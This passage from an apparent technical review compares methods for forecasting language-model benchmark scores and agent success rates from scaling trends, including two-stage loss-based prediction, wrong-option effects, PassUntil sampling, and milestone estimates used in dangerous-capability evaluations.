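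They plotted accuracy against loss on general text and judged success by whether the points were close to a straight line after a simple transformation, such as the exponential in Gadre's formula. They did not test forecasts by fitting a curve to small models and measuring its error on a larger one. They counted a task as a failure if accuracy stayed flat and then rose along a sigmoid, because such a curve is difficult to extrapolate. Bhagia and colleagues use this kind of curve, so their method could still produce a good forecast for a task that fails the straight-line test.

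| Study | Tests | Accuracy fitted to | Furthest extrapolation in compute | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues | 8 | Loss on correct answers | About 200 times | Error of the forecast |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12, apparently 5 in the comparison with two stages | Training compute | 6.7 times | Error of the forecast |
| Lourie and colleagues | 46 | Loss on general text | None | Shape of the trend |

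Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the choice of tests. Bhagia and colleagues removed two tests on which small models did not improve steadily, and Krajewski and colleagues chose popular benchmarks and ignored scores near chance. Lourie and colleagues kept all 46 tasks, so their 39% is a better guide to what happens when a forecaster picks a test without first checking that it has a trend. It is a poor guide to forecast accuracy on tests that do have one.

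The first two papers differ on whether a forecast should use loss at all. Four tests appear in both. The direct formula did far better on the two ARC tests, with an error of 0.7 points on ARC Challenge against 10.4 for the 7B ladder forecast. The ladder forecast did better on HellaSwag (an error of 1.2 points against 3.0) and PIQA (0.8 against 1.5), even though it extrapolated more than ten times as far. Bhagia and colleagues also tried merging their two stages into a single formula. Its forecasts were slightly worse on average, but it had seven constants to fit to only 16 models, which is much harder than fitting Krajewski's two. None of these papers provides a fair test, which would use the same models, the same tests and an extrapolation of 100 times or more.

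Any forecast based on general text has another problem. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between training datasets. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset looked better when they measured loss on web text, and the other when they used computer code. A trend can also depend on the details of an experiment. CommonsenseQA had no steady trend in Gadre's experiments but a clean one in another group's, which used different models and a different number of answer options.

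The link between loss and ability seems to be much more dependable when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same data, even when they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This is more useful to a developer planning a larger version of an existing model than to an outsider forecasting a model whose training data is secret and probably new.

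*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict accuracy from earlier accuracy and token-level losses, which avoids having to choose a formula. It reports an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves.

### Tests from 2026

Newer experiments suggest that two-stage prediction works when the extrapolation is short and the small models already show some ability. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used a method based on Meta's to predict the results of a training run with eight times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The predictions were close to the actual loss on correct answers and the actual score on CORE, which averages results on many tasks.

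A harder test uses Delphi, a series of openly available models from the Marin project. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of the models, Marin published its forecast in advance and predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%. That model has 25 billion parameters and took 10^23 FLOP to train, about 300 times as much compute as the models used for the forecast. Marin also forecast benchmark scores. Its smaller models scored near chance, so it fitted the curve from loss to accuracy on other developers' models.

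van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, examined how well this works for GSM8K, where the largest Delphi model solves 25.9% of the problems. They first fitted both stages on smaller Delphi models alone. The second stage then had to find a sigmoid through a row of scores close to zero, and predicted almost no improvement. The forecasts were wrong by 16 to 24 points. The loss on worked solutions was improving all along, but the data contained no information about the loss at which accuracy would start to rise.

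Adding 11 stronger models from other developers made the sigmoid fit well. But when the researchers left enough of the larger Delphi models out of the fit, the first stage predicted the loss less accurately. The largest model lies near the steepest part of the curve, so small errors in the predicted loss became large errors in the predicted accuracy. Van Adrichem and colleagues also point out that a developer training a model beyond the scale of any publicly available one would have no stronger models to add. The second stage would then lack data when a forecast of new abilities would be most valuable.

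Their alternative is to make the test easier until weak models score above zero. In the version that worked best on Delphi, they add the logits of a stronger model that has seen the solution to the logits of the model under test. A number H sets the strength of this hint, and H = 0 is the ordinary test. They then fit one sigmoid to all the results:

accuracy = max(F, ℓ + (u − ℓ)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

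Here C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), F is a floor, and ℓ and u are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid. Apart from the floor and the two limits, the log-odds of success rise linearly with the logarithm of compute and the strength of the hint. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the ordinary test.

Using models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, this method predicted the largest model's GSM8K score to within 3 points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same smaller models' unhinted scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. The result was sensitive to chance differences between training runs. Across nine choices of fitting data, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several runs at most model sizes, but 10.2 points when they used one run at each size. The method also requires a correct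 solution to every problem, and this version requires a stronger model with the same tokenizer.

Most of these tests involve models that are small by current standards. Apart from Llama 3 and the Google and OpenAI models that Finnveden checked, the largest model whose accuracy was predicted is Bhagia's 13B model, which took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Most of the tests also use models that have only been pretrained. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the loss on worked solutions followed model size much less regularly in released models with further training, which made two-stage prediction unworkable for them.

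*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits a sigmoid to the best accuracy that models reach at each level of pretraining compute, because models with similar pretraining compute can score very differently after further training. The curve forecasts the accuracy developers could achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute, but not how any particular model will score.

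## Why the probability of wrong answers also matters

Two-stage prediction usually doesn't account for the wrong options in a multiple-choice test, although one of them may gain probability as fast as the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that such shifts in the probabilities of wrong options make benchmark scores harder to predict than loss. They measured how much of the correlation with training compute remained after each step in the calculation from a model's raw probabilities to its final score.

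### From log-probability to accuracy

The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct option, measured against everything the model could have written, and converts it into a probability. The evaluator then ignores everything except the options on offer and works out the correct option's share of their total probability:

share = p(correct) / (sum of p over all the options).

The model gets the question right if the correct option has the largest share of the probability. Some researchers prefer the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each option's share and its ideal value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). This score changes gradually as the shares change, and lower is better.

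Schaeffer and colleagues used twelve benchmarks and five model families, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. The table compares how closely each measure follows compute on ARC Challenge, their main example.

| Measure | ARC Challenge questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct option | About 90% |
| Probability of the correct option | About 90% |
| Share among the offered options | About 40% |
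| Brier score | Little or no change |
| Accuracy | Lower still |

The first two rows are equal because they show rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, and taking a logarithm doesn't change that order. The correlation drops sharply when the calculation includes the wrong options. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. For each of the three kinds of correlation used, the measures were in the expected order in at least 82% of combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

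The method itself causes part of the final drop, from share to accuracy. Accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1, so even a perfectly regular change can't produce a perfect correlation. If the four smallest of eight models get a question wrong and the four largest get it right, the rank correlation is 0.87. If only the smallest gets it wrong, the correlation is 0.58 (own arithmetic). The drop from about 90% to 40% is better evidence, because both measures are continuous.

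### The margin over the strongest rival

Two invented models show what the wrong options do. Both give the correct option a probability of 0.02 (own arithmetic).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wrong options | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.005, 0.005 |
| Log-probability of the correct option | −3.91 | −3.91 |
| Share of the correct option | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Pairwise log-odds against the strongest rival | +0.69 | −0.92 |
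| Result | Right | Wrong |

A forecaster who recorded only the log-probability of the correct option would think the two models equally good. Accuracy depends on whether the correct option is more probable than the most probable wrong one, and the pairwise log-odds between the two are positive exactly when it is. The correct option's share of the total probability on the options doesn't always determine this. With four options, a share above 0.5 always means a right answer and a share below 0.25 always means a wrong one, but a share in between can mean either. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a correct option with a probability of 0.4. The model answers correctly if the rest is spread evenly over the wrong options and incorrectly if the rest is all on one of them.

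In their data, the probability of the correct option contained little information about its share of the total probability given to all the options. On MathQA and on MMLU's conceptual physics questions, nearly any probability could occur with any share. The Brier score is calculated from the shares, so it can't recover the information lost in calculating them.

Predicting when a model will start to get a question right therefore means predicting when two trends will cross. Suppose the log-probability of the correct option is currently 0.5 below that of the most likely wrong option, and that with every tenfold increase in compute the first rises by 0.50 and the second by 0.40. The correct option will become the more likely one after compute has grown 100,000 times. If the wrong option rises by 0.35 instead, about 2,200 times is enough, and if it rises by 0.50, the model never gets the question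 right (own arithmetic). Both trends may be smooth and easy to measure, but the crossing point depends on the small difference between their slopes.

### Can forecasters predict the wrong options?

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of the correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute increases. This is plausible, since a model that has learned what kind of answer a question calls for will give all the options a higher probability. They suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option of every question, which might help predict when the model will switch to the correct one. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They leave open whether anyone can extrapolate such trends accurately, and they did not test any forecasts on larger models.

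They also argue that averaging over a whole benchmark does not cancel out these fluctuations, because accuracy is not a linear function of the probabilities. This seems too pessimistic for large benchmarks. Suppose the correct answer's margin over the most likely wrong answer is normally distributed across questions, with a standard deviation of 1 nat. As the average margin rises from −0.5 to 0 and then 0.5, accuracy rises from 31% to 50% and then 69% (own arithmetic). Overall accuracy follows a smooth S-shaped curve even if nobody can predict which questions the model will get right.

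Two-stage prediction may work despite ignoring the wrong options because the curve from loss to accuracy already includes their average effect, provided that the wrong options keep the same relation to the correct one in larger models. This may also explain why Bhagia and colleagues got worse forecasts on average when they included the wrong options. As Schaeffer and colleagues note, the average probability of wrong options over many questions is a poor guide to the probability of any particular one, and a single wrong option with a higher probability than the correct one is enough to make the model answer wrongly. The objection to ignoring wrong options is therefore most serious for forecasts about individual questions, small tests, and abilities for which the relation between right and wrong answers is about to change.

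### Thresholds that remain in continuous measures

The 2023 "mirage" paper attributed many sudden jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which suggests that a continuous measure should remove them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found two tests on which the jumps remained under a continuous measure. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved them at regular intervals, and compared their loss on the training text with their scores on 12 tests. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, regardless of size.

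On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. The scores of another 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. Both measures began to show real improvement at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score fell before that, but it can fall without a model learning anything about the questions. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives each of the four options 25% scores 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing, and the models did not score that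 low until they reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues' finding is compatible with the smooth trends that Schaeffer and colleagues found. Du and colleagues compare the probability of the correct option with the level for guessing, so they appear to mean its share of the total probability given to the options. That share stays flat if all the options gain probability in proportion, even while the raw log-probability of the correct one rises. Du and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier study by Xia and colleagues, in which the correct and wrong options in BIG-Bench tasks both became steadily more probable during training and their probabilities separated only near the end.

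The threshold might mark when a model learns to answer in the required format. Bhagia and colleagues' small models, for example, stayed at chance because the options were lettered. However, Du and colleagues used similar prompts for MMLU and RACE, a reading test, and scores on RACE improved smoothly. They think MMLU has a threshold because it is harder. They did not apply continuous measures to GSM8K, where exact-match scoring may have hidden gradual progress, as it did with the Delphi models.

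If a threshold η in the loss is known, a scaling law gives the model size at which the ability appears. For a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues use L(N) = E + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ and α are fitted constants. The ability then appears at

N = N₀·(η − E)^(−1/α).

But a forecaster can't calculate η from models whose loss is still above it, since their scores are flat. The figure of 2.2 also doesn't carry over to other developers' models, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. Du and colleagues warn, too, that larger models may not have further thresholds. Their result explains how a forecast can miss an ability entirely, but it doesn't let forecasters predict the next one.

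### Training runs that differ only by chance

A jump can also come from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of the same model, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters, among other things. Forecasters usually have one training run at each size, so they can't see how much results vary between seeds.

In one experiment, the researchers trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high. The share of successful runs and their average score changed much more gradually, except for a sharp change between two and three layers.

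The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, because one badly predicted digit is enough to make the whole answer wrong. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't be the only reason for the split.

They also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training it from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took copies of the trained model, reset the final layers to random values, and trained the copies further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most copies scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some copies still scored close to zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20% of the mixture, all copies scored at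 about that level or higher. A model three times as large needed less MMLU data to reach the same point. The copies' losses on MMLU also fell into separate groups, but their losses on the training mixture formed a single smooth peak, so a forecaster who looked only at the training loss would have had no sign that there were two kinds of outcome.

Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive model sizes. The average score rises smoothly from 22% to 48% to 73%, but each run scores either 90% or 5%. A forecaster with one run at each size would see a sudden jump from failure to success 64% of the time. In another 20% of cases, a larger model would fail where a smaller one had succeeded.

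Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecaster has to predict both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. This would require many runs at each model size, which is practical only for small models. Van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts for GSM8K became much more accurate when they averaged several runs, so chance differences between runs also matter outside toy problems. But the clearest evidence that runs fall into two separate groups comes from very small models and from a model with deliberately damaged layers. It is unknown whether complete training runs of large models split in the same way.

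### Questions on which models first get worse

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer another explanation for flat scores. They tested 56 openly available models and sorted the questions in each test by how well the weaker models did on them. They measured performance with a penalty of (1 − share)², where share is the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options. As compute increased, performance on the hardest MMLU questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. The early trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began its second rise. Five BIG-Bench tasks showed similar patterns to varying degrees.

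The hard questions often contain a tempting wrong answer. One MMLU question asks what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface, and the correct answer is "None of these". Wu and Lo give the probability shares for three Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order.

| Parameters | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Pairwise log-odds (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
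| 70 million | 0.11 | 0.30 | −1.0 |
| 160 million | 0.02 | 0.57 | −3.3 |
| 1 billion | 0.18 | 0.34 | −0.6 |

A straight line through the first two models would predict that the third does even worse. When Wu and Lo measured the correct option's raw probability instead of its share, the declines disappeared on two of the three tests they checked, including a set of arithmetic problems. On the hardest questions in those two tests, the raw probability was always close to zero, and the decline appeared only when the correct option was compared with the wrong ones. The raw measure was also easier to extrapolate on those tests but followed accuracy less closely, the same trade-off that Schaeffer and colleagues found.

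For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest a form of double descent, in which a model first overfits its data (learns its accidental details) and then improves again as it grows. This is less convincing, since Du and colleagues note that language models usually underfit during pretraining. The sorting may also have produced part of the pattern. If weak models are mostly guessing, the "easy" questions will include many on which they favoured the right answer by chance. Stronger models would not repeat those chance results, so scores on these questions would fall and scores on the "hard" ones would rise. Sorting the questions with half of the weak models and plotting the results of the other half would partly test this. Wu and Lo found no such pattern on ARC or HellaSwag, where scores improve steadily with compute.

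Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the point where accuracy takes off:

1. Divide the questions into easy, medium and hard groups.
2. Fit a curve to performance on the easy group and another to performance on the hard group, using polynomials of degree 5 and 2 in the logarithm of compute.
3. Extend both curves to larger models and take the average.
4. Convert the average into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same small models.

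On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise in accuracy, which an ordinary sigmoid fitted to the small models' accuracy missed. On the arithmetic problems, the sigmoid also gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration. On a test of analogies, where accuracy had been falling slightly, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted a rise that was somewhat too large, and the sigmoid predicted no rise.

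These results are promising, but they weren't forecasts made in advance. Wu and Lo chose the take-off point by looking at the full accuracy curve, including the models they were trying to predict. They also chose the polynomial degrees to suit the shapes they had already seen. Other degrees often failed, as degrees 4 and 6 did for the hard group. With an earlier cut-off on MMLU, the degree-5 curve for the easy group also failed. A polynomial eventually rises or falls steeply, so the method can at best predict the start of a rise. A convincing test would fix the cut-off and the degrees first and then apply them to new benchmarks.

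### When nobody can list the wrong answers

All the results on wrong options come from multiple-choice tests, which list only a few, whereas an open-ended question has endless possible wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues expect that similar problems may arise with open-ended questions but did not study them. They cite Lyu and colleagues, who showed that multiple-choice scores often differ from results when models write their own answers. Wu and Lo say that extending their method to written answers would require a continuous measure that separates easy questions from hard ones and also tracks accuracy.

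How much the probabilities of wrong answers matter depends on how the model picks its answer. Suppose the answer is a single token and the correct one has a probability of 0.3. The remaining 0.7 could be split evenly among seven wrong answers, or one wrong answer could have 0.4 and three others 0.1 each.

| How the model answers | Success if wrong answers are spread out | Success with one strong rival |
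|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 56% | 32% |
| Always the most probable token | 100% | 0% |

With plain sampling, the success rate is the total probability of all correct answers, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided among wrong ones. A forecaster therefore needs to count every correct answer, including different wordings, but doesn't need to list the wrong ones. At lower temperatures, a wrong answer with high probability can affect the success rate. It can also do so in majority voting, where a common wrong answer can outvote the correct one no matter how many attempts the model makes.

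## Forecasting from success rates too small for ordinary tests

When models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, a weak model often scores zero. A score of zero in 100 attempts shows only that the success rate is probably below about 3%. The true rate could be 1 in 100,000, which has log-odds of −11.5 (own arithmetic). From there, the log-odds can rise a long way before the score does. A forecaster who can measure such small rates can extrapolate their trend before ordinary tests detect any successes.

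Measuring very small success rates takes many attempts, and it is easy to confuse the results of many attempts with progress. A model with a success rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100,000 attempts (own arithmetic), even though nearly all its answers are wrong. The 63% describes what a current model can do with more attempts, while a forecast of capability has to predict how often a future model will succeed in one attempt.

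### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proposed a method called PassUntil. The evaluator samples and checks answers one at a time until r are correct. If this takes K attempts, the maximum likelihood estimate of the success rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after about 100,000 attempts. They counted successes instead of calculating the rate from the probability of a reference solution because a problem can have several correct solutions, and a model can produce the same text from different sequences of tokens.

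Stopping at the first success gives a rough estimate. For a single problem, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true rate is about 150 times the lower end. The estimate is also too high on average, because a lucky early success makes it very large. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is nearly 7 in 1,000 when sampling stops at the first success (r = 1) and about 2 in 1,000 when it stops at the second (r = 2) (own arithmetic). Averaging over many problems reduces the noise but not this bias.

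PassUntil works only on tasks where guessing almost never succeeds. In a test of naming films from emojis, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "it", because a model could produce them by chance.

To extend the trend, they assume that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls towards zero as a power of the number of parameters N, with the same exponent for every token, and that one solution is much more probable than the others. The success rate is then

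success rate = e^(−c·N^(−α)),

where c and α are fitted constants. Hu and colleagues call this the task scaling law. It is the formula that Krajewski and colleagues later fitted to benchmark accuracy, with parameters in place of compute. On this law, ln(−ln(success rate)) is a straight line against ln N, whereas the log-odds are not. The difference matters a lot when a forecast starts from very low rates. In the table, both curves go through the same two measurements (own arithmetic).

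| Model size | Task scaling law | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 10 times (measured) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 times | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 times | 8.3% | 91% |

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of the largest. They first fitted one curve to the average success rate on each test, then a separate curve to each problem, because an easy problem can reach a high success rate while a hard one is still near zero.

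| Test | Actual rate | Forecast from one curve | Error relative to actual rate | Forecast from a curve per problem | Error relative to actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), code series | 5.99% | 6.55% | +9% | 5.99% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% | +21% | 4.40% | +3% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | +9% | 0.352% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | −9% | 0.311% | +19% |

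The 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues emphasise is the best of four results, and an error that small must be partly luck because the estimates for single problems are so rough. The average error is 6% when each problem has its own curve and 12% when all problems share one (own arithmetic). Even 21% is a small error for a rate that an ordinary test would barely detect. But the largest model took only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest (own arithmetic), so the test is weak evidence about long extrapolations.

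The forecasts for single problems also relied on the probabilities of the reference solutions, because the smaller models had too few successes on the hardest problems to fit a curve. For these problems, Hu and colleagues predicted the largest model's loss on the reference solution and converted it into a success rate, using the relationship they had found on easier problems. They stress that loss alone would not have been enough, because the conversion requires measured success rates.

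### Tasks that depart from the law

Hu and colleagues also tested their models on eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five tasks, success rates rose increasingly faster than the task scaling law predicts, so a forecast fitted to the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the curves lacked one or two points.

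Many researchers attribute sudden jumps to tasks that require several steps. Hu and colleagues prove that this can't explain the acceleration they found. If each step follows the task scaling law with its own exponent, the chain of steps improves more and more slowly relative to the law. The steps that improve fastest produce the early gains, and the step that improves most slowly limits the later ones.

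For example, suppose a task has two steps that a small model each gets right with probability e^(−5), or 0.7%. Every tenfold increase in size divides the loss on one step by 10 and the loss on the other by only 1.25. The success rate on the task is then 0.005% for the small model and 1.1% for one ten times larger. A forecaster who extended the law from these two points would predict 13% and 40% for the next two tenfold increases, but the actual rates would be 3.9% and 7.7% (own arithmetic). Forecasts of long reasoning chains based on early gains can therefore be much too optimistic, even when every step improves smoothly.

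Hu and colleagues suggest that the acceleration occurs because a model may contain several mechanisms for solving the same task. If one starts out weak but improves faster than the others, it eventually takes over. A curve with two mechanisms fits their data better than the simple law, but this is weak evidence because the curve has more adjustable constants. They acknowledge that they have not checked whether the mechanisms exist. They fitted curves to these tasks but did not forecast them. Early measurements may contain no sign of a mechanism that has yet to take over.

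### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had already described a forecast of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, which OpenAI made from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, before GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) over a set of problems falls as a power of compute. The forecast was very accurate for the problems OpenAI reported on.

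OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems. It divided the rest into six groups by difficulty and published a graph only for the third-easiest group. OpenAI reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. Hu and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not disclose the details of its method and that it acknowledged it could not predict some abilities.

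The forecast excluded problems that a small model never solved, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and even one such problem would make the average impossible to calculate. But a new ability would show up on these problems, so the forecast's accuracy on the others is little evidence of how accurate it would be here.

The average log pass rate also doesn't determine the average pass rate. A model that solves each of two problems 50% of the time has the same average log pass rate as one that always solves the first and solves the second 25% of the time, but their average pass rates are 50% and 62.5% (own arithmetic).

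Later researchers have publicly repeated this kind of forecast. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses models trained with less compute to predict how the one trained with the most will do on MATH, a set of competition problems. It compares forecasts based on compute, on parameters and training tokens, and on the probabilities of reference solutions. It also fits each law separately for different numbers of attempts per problem, and the fitted constants change with that number. Forecasters therefore can't simply reuse a law fitted to success in 100 attempts to predict a future model's success in one.

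### Multiplying success rates over milestones

Sampling 100,000 short answers may be affordable, but running an agent 100,000 times on a task that takes hours usually isn't. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) proposed two cheaper ways to estimate a low success rate, and *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) explained and tested both. Both methods estimate the success rate of an existing model, so forecasting with them requires applying them to a series of models and extending the trend.

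The milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent has to complete in a fixed order. The evaluator measures the success rate of each stage separately, starting the agent from a state in which the earlier stages are already complete, and multiplies the rates:

P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(last stage, given all earlier ones).

As with a chain of reasoning steps, the success rates of the stages can be multiplied even if the stages are not independent, but the prepared starting states have to resemble the ones the agent would reach by itself.

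If a task has five stages and an agent completes each of them 10% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 100,000 attempts. With 100 trials per stage, or 500 short runs in total, the evaluator sees about ten successes at each stage and can typically estimate the overall rate to within a factor of two (own arithmetic). Højmark and colleagues prove that, if the method's assumptions hold, this estimate never varies more than an estimate from the same number of complete runs.

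Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with two to eight milestones, such as debugging a program or following clues through a series of folders. The agents used GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5-turbo. For each task, they ran the agent 100 times from start to finish and 100 times per milestone. They started later stages from one of the agent's own successful attempts at the previous stage, whereas Phuong and colleagues had started them from a human-written solution.

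The method worked well when a complete run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone in order. The measured rate was then inside the estimate's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate was above the interval for seven tasks.

| Task | Measured success, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
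|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Debugging program | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Food sales | 95% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Double then double | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

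The milestone estimate was too low on every task, by 14 percentage points on average (own arithmetic). Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the agent solving tasks without following the prescribed route. On the task about volumes of freon, the agent reached the right final answer in 91% of runs but submitted all the expected values in only 58%. The researchers chose highly sequential tasks, which suit the method. They expect larger errors on realistic work, such as fixing several bugs in a large codebase, which an agent can often do in any order.

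The largest proportional error was on the task with the lowest success rate, where the estimate was 30 times too low. That figure is uncertain because it rests on three successes in 100 runs, but the estimate was too low even with strict grading. Only seven of 100 attempts at the task's first milestone succeeded, and these solutions were poor starting points for the next stage. When the researchers started that stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. The choice of starting state can therefore change an estimate of a low rate more than tenfold. No other task had a success rate below 25%, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about rates such as 1 in 100,000, where the method would be most useful.

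A constant underestimate would do little harm to a forecast, because it would shift the whole trend without changing its slope. But better models may well find more ways around the prescribed milestones. If so, the underestimate would grow from one model to the next, and the forecast would predict too little progress.

### Counting an expert's help in bits

If an agent can't get through a stage at all, Phuong and colleagues have an expert help it, using a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model proposes N continuations, and software sorts them from most to least probable. The expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking number i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, so the first proposal costs 1 bit, the second 2.6 and the third 3.6. Adding up the bits over the whole task gives

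estimated success rate = 2^(−total bits).

The formula assigns a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)) to proposal number i. The probabilities for an endless list of proposals add up to 1, and they fall slowly enough to leave some probability for proposals far down the list.

Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates were far too low on all ten tasks and correlated little with the measured success rates. The average estimate was 3%, compared with a measured average of 58% (calculated for this report). On "Double then double", where the agent only has to keep doubling a number, the estimate was 0.4%, but the agent succeeded 96% of the time.

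The method is inaccurate because it halves the estimated success rate even at a perfect step. An agent whose first proposal is right at eight steps in a row gets an estimate of 1 in 256, or 0.4%, even if it would never have made a mistake alone. The method samples from the proposals an expert would choose, so it should weight each step by the ratio of the model's probability of making that choice to the expert's. This ratio is close to 1 when almost any proposal would work, but the method never uses a factor above 1/2.

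A conversion table from bits to success rates can't fix this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end. Each step raises the number of bits but hardly changes the success rate. Eventually the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, so the table would need two very different success rates for the same number of bits.

The number of bits might still show whether successive models need less help on the same task, but a forecaster couldn't convert that trend into a success rate. An expert also has to read the proposals at each step, so Højmark and colleagues could run each task only three times.

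### When every attempt fails

Sometimes an agent fails every trial at every milestone. In Phuong and colleagues' task "Implement paper", two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 model failed all ten unaided trials at each of the four milestones. Before the test, Phuong and colleagues assumed that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at each milestone, independently of the others. Under that assumption, the 40 failures gave an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one run.

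A bound like this depends partly on how finely the evaluator divides the task. With the same assumptions, ten failures at a milestone give an average estimate of 1/12 for its success rate. If the agent fails every trial, dividing the task into eight milestones instead of four makes the average estimate for the whole task about 20,000 times lower (own arithmetic). Failures on smaller pieces of work are stronger evidence of inability, but part of the reduction comes from assuming that the milestones' success rates are unrelated. An agent that fails at one milestone because it can't use the software will probably fail at the others for the same reason, and would succeed at many of them once it learned to use it.

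In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what the same 40 failures imply about an agent that keeps trying. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose an agent must pass four milestones and makes 100 attempts, each at a single milestone with a 1% chance of success. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the chance is 1.8% (own arithmetic).

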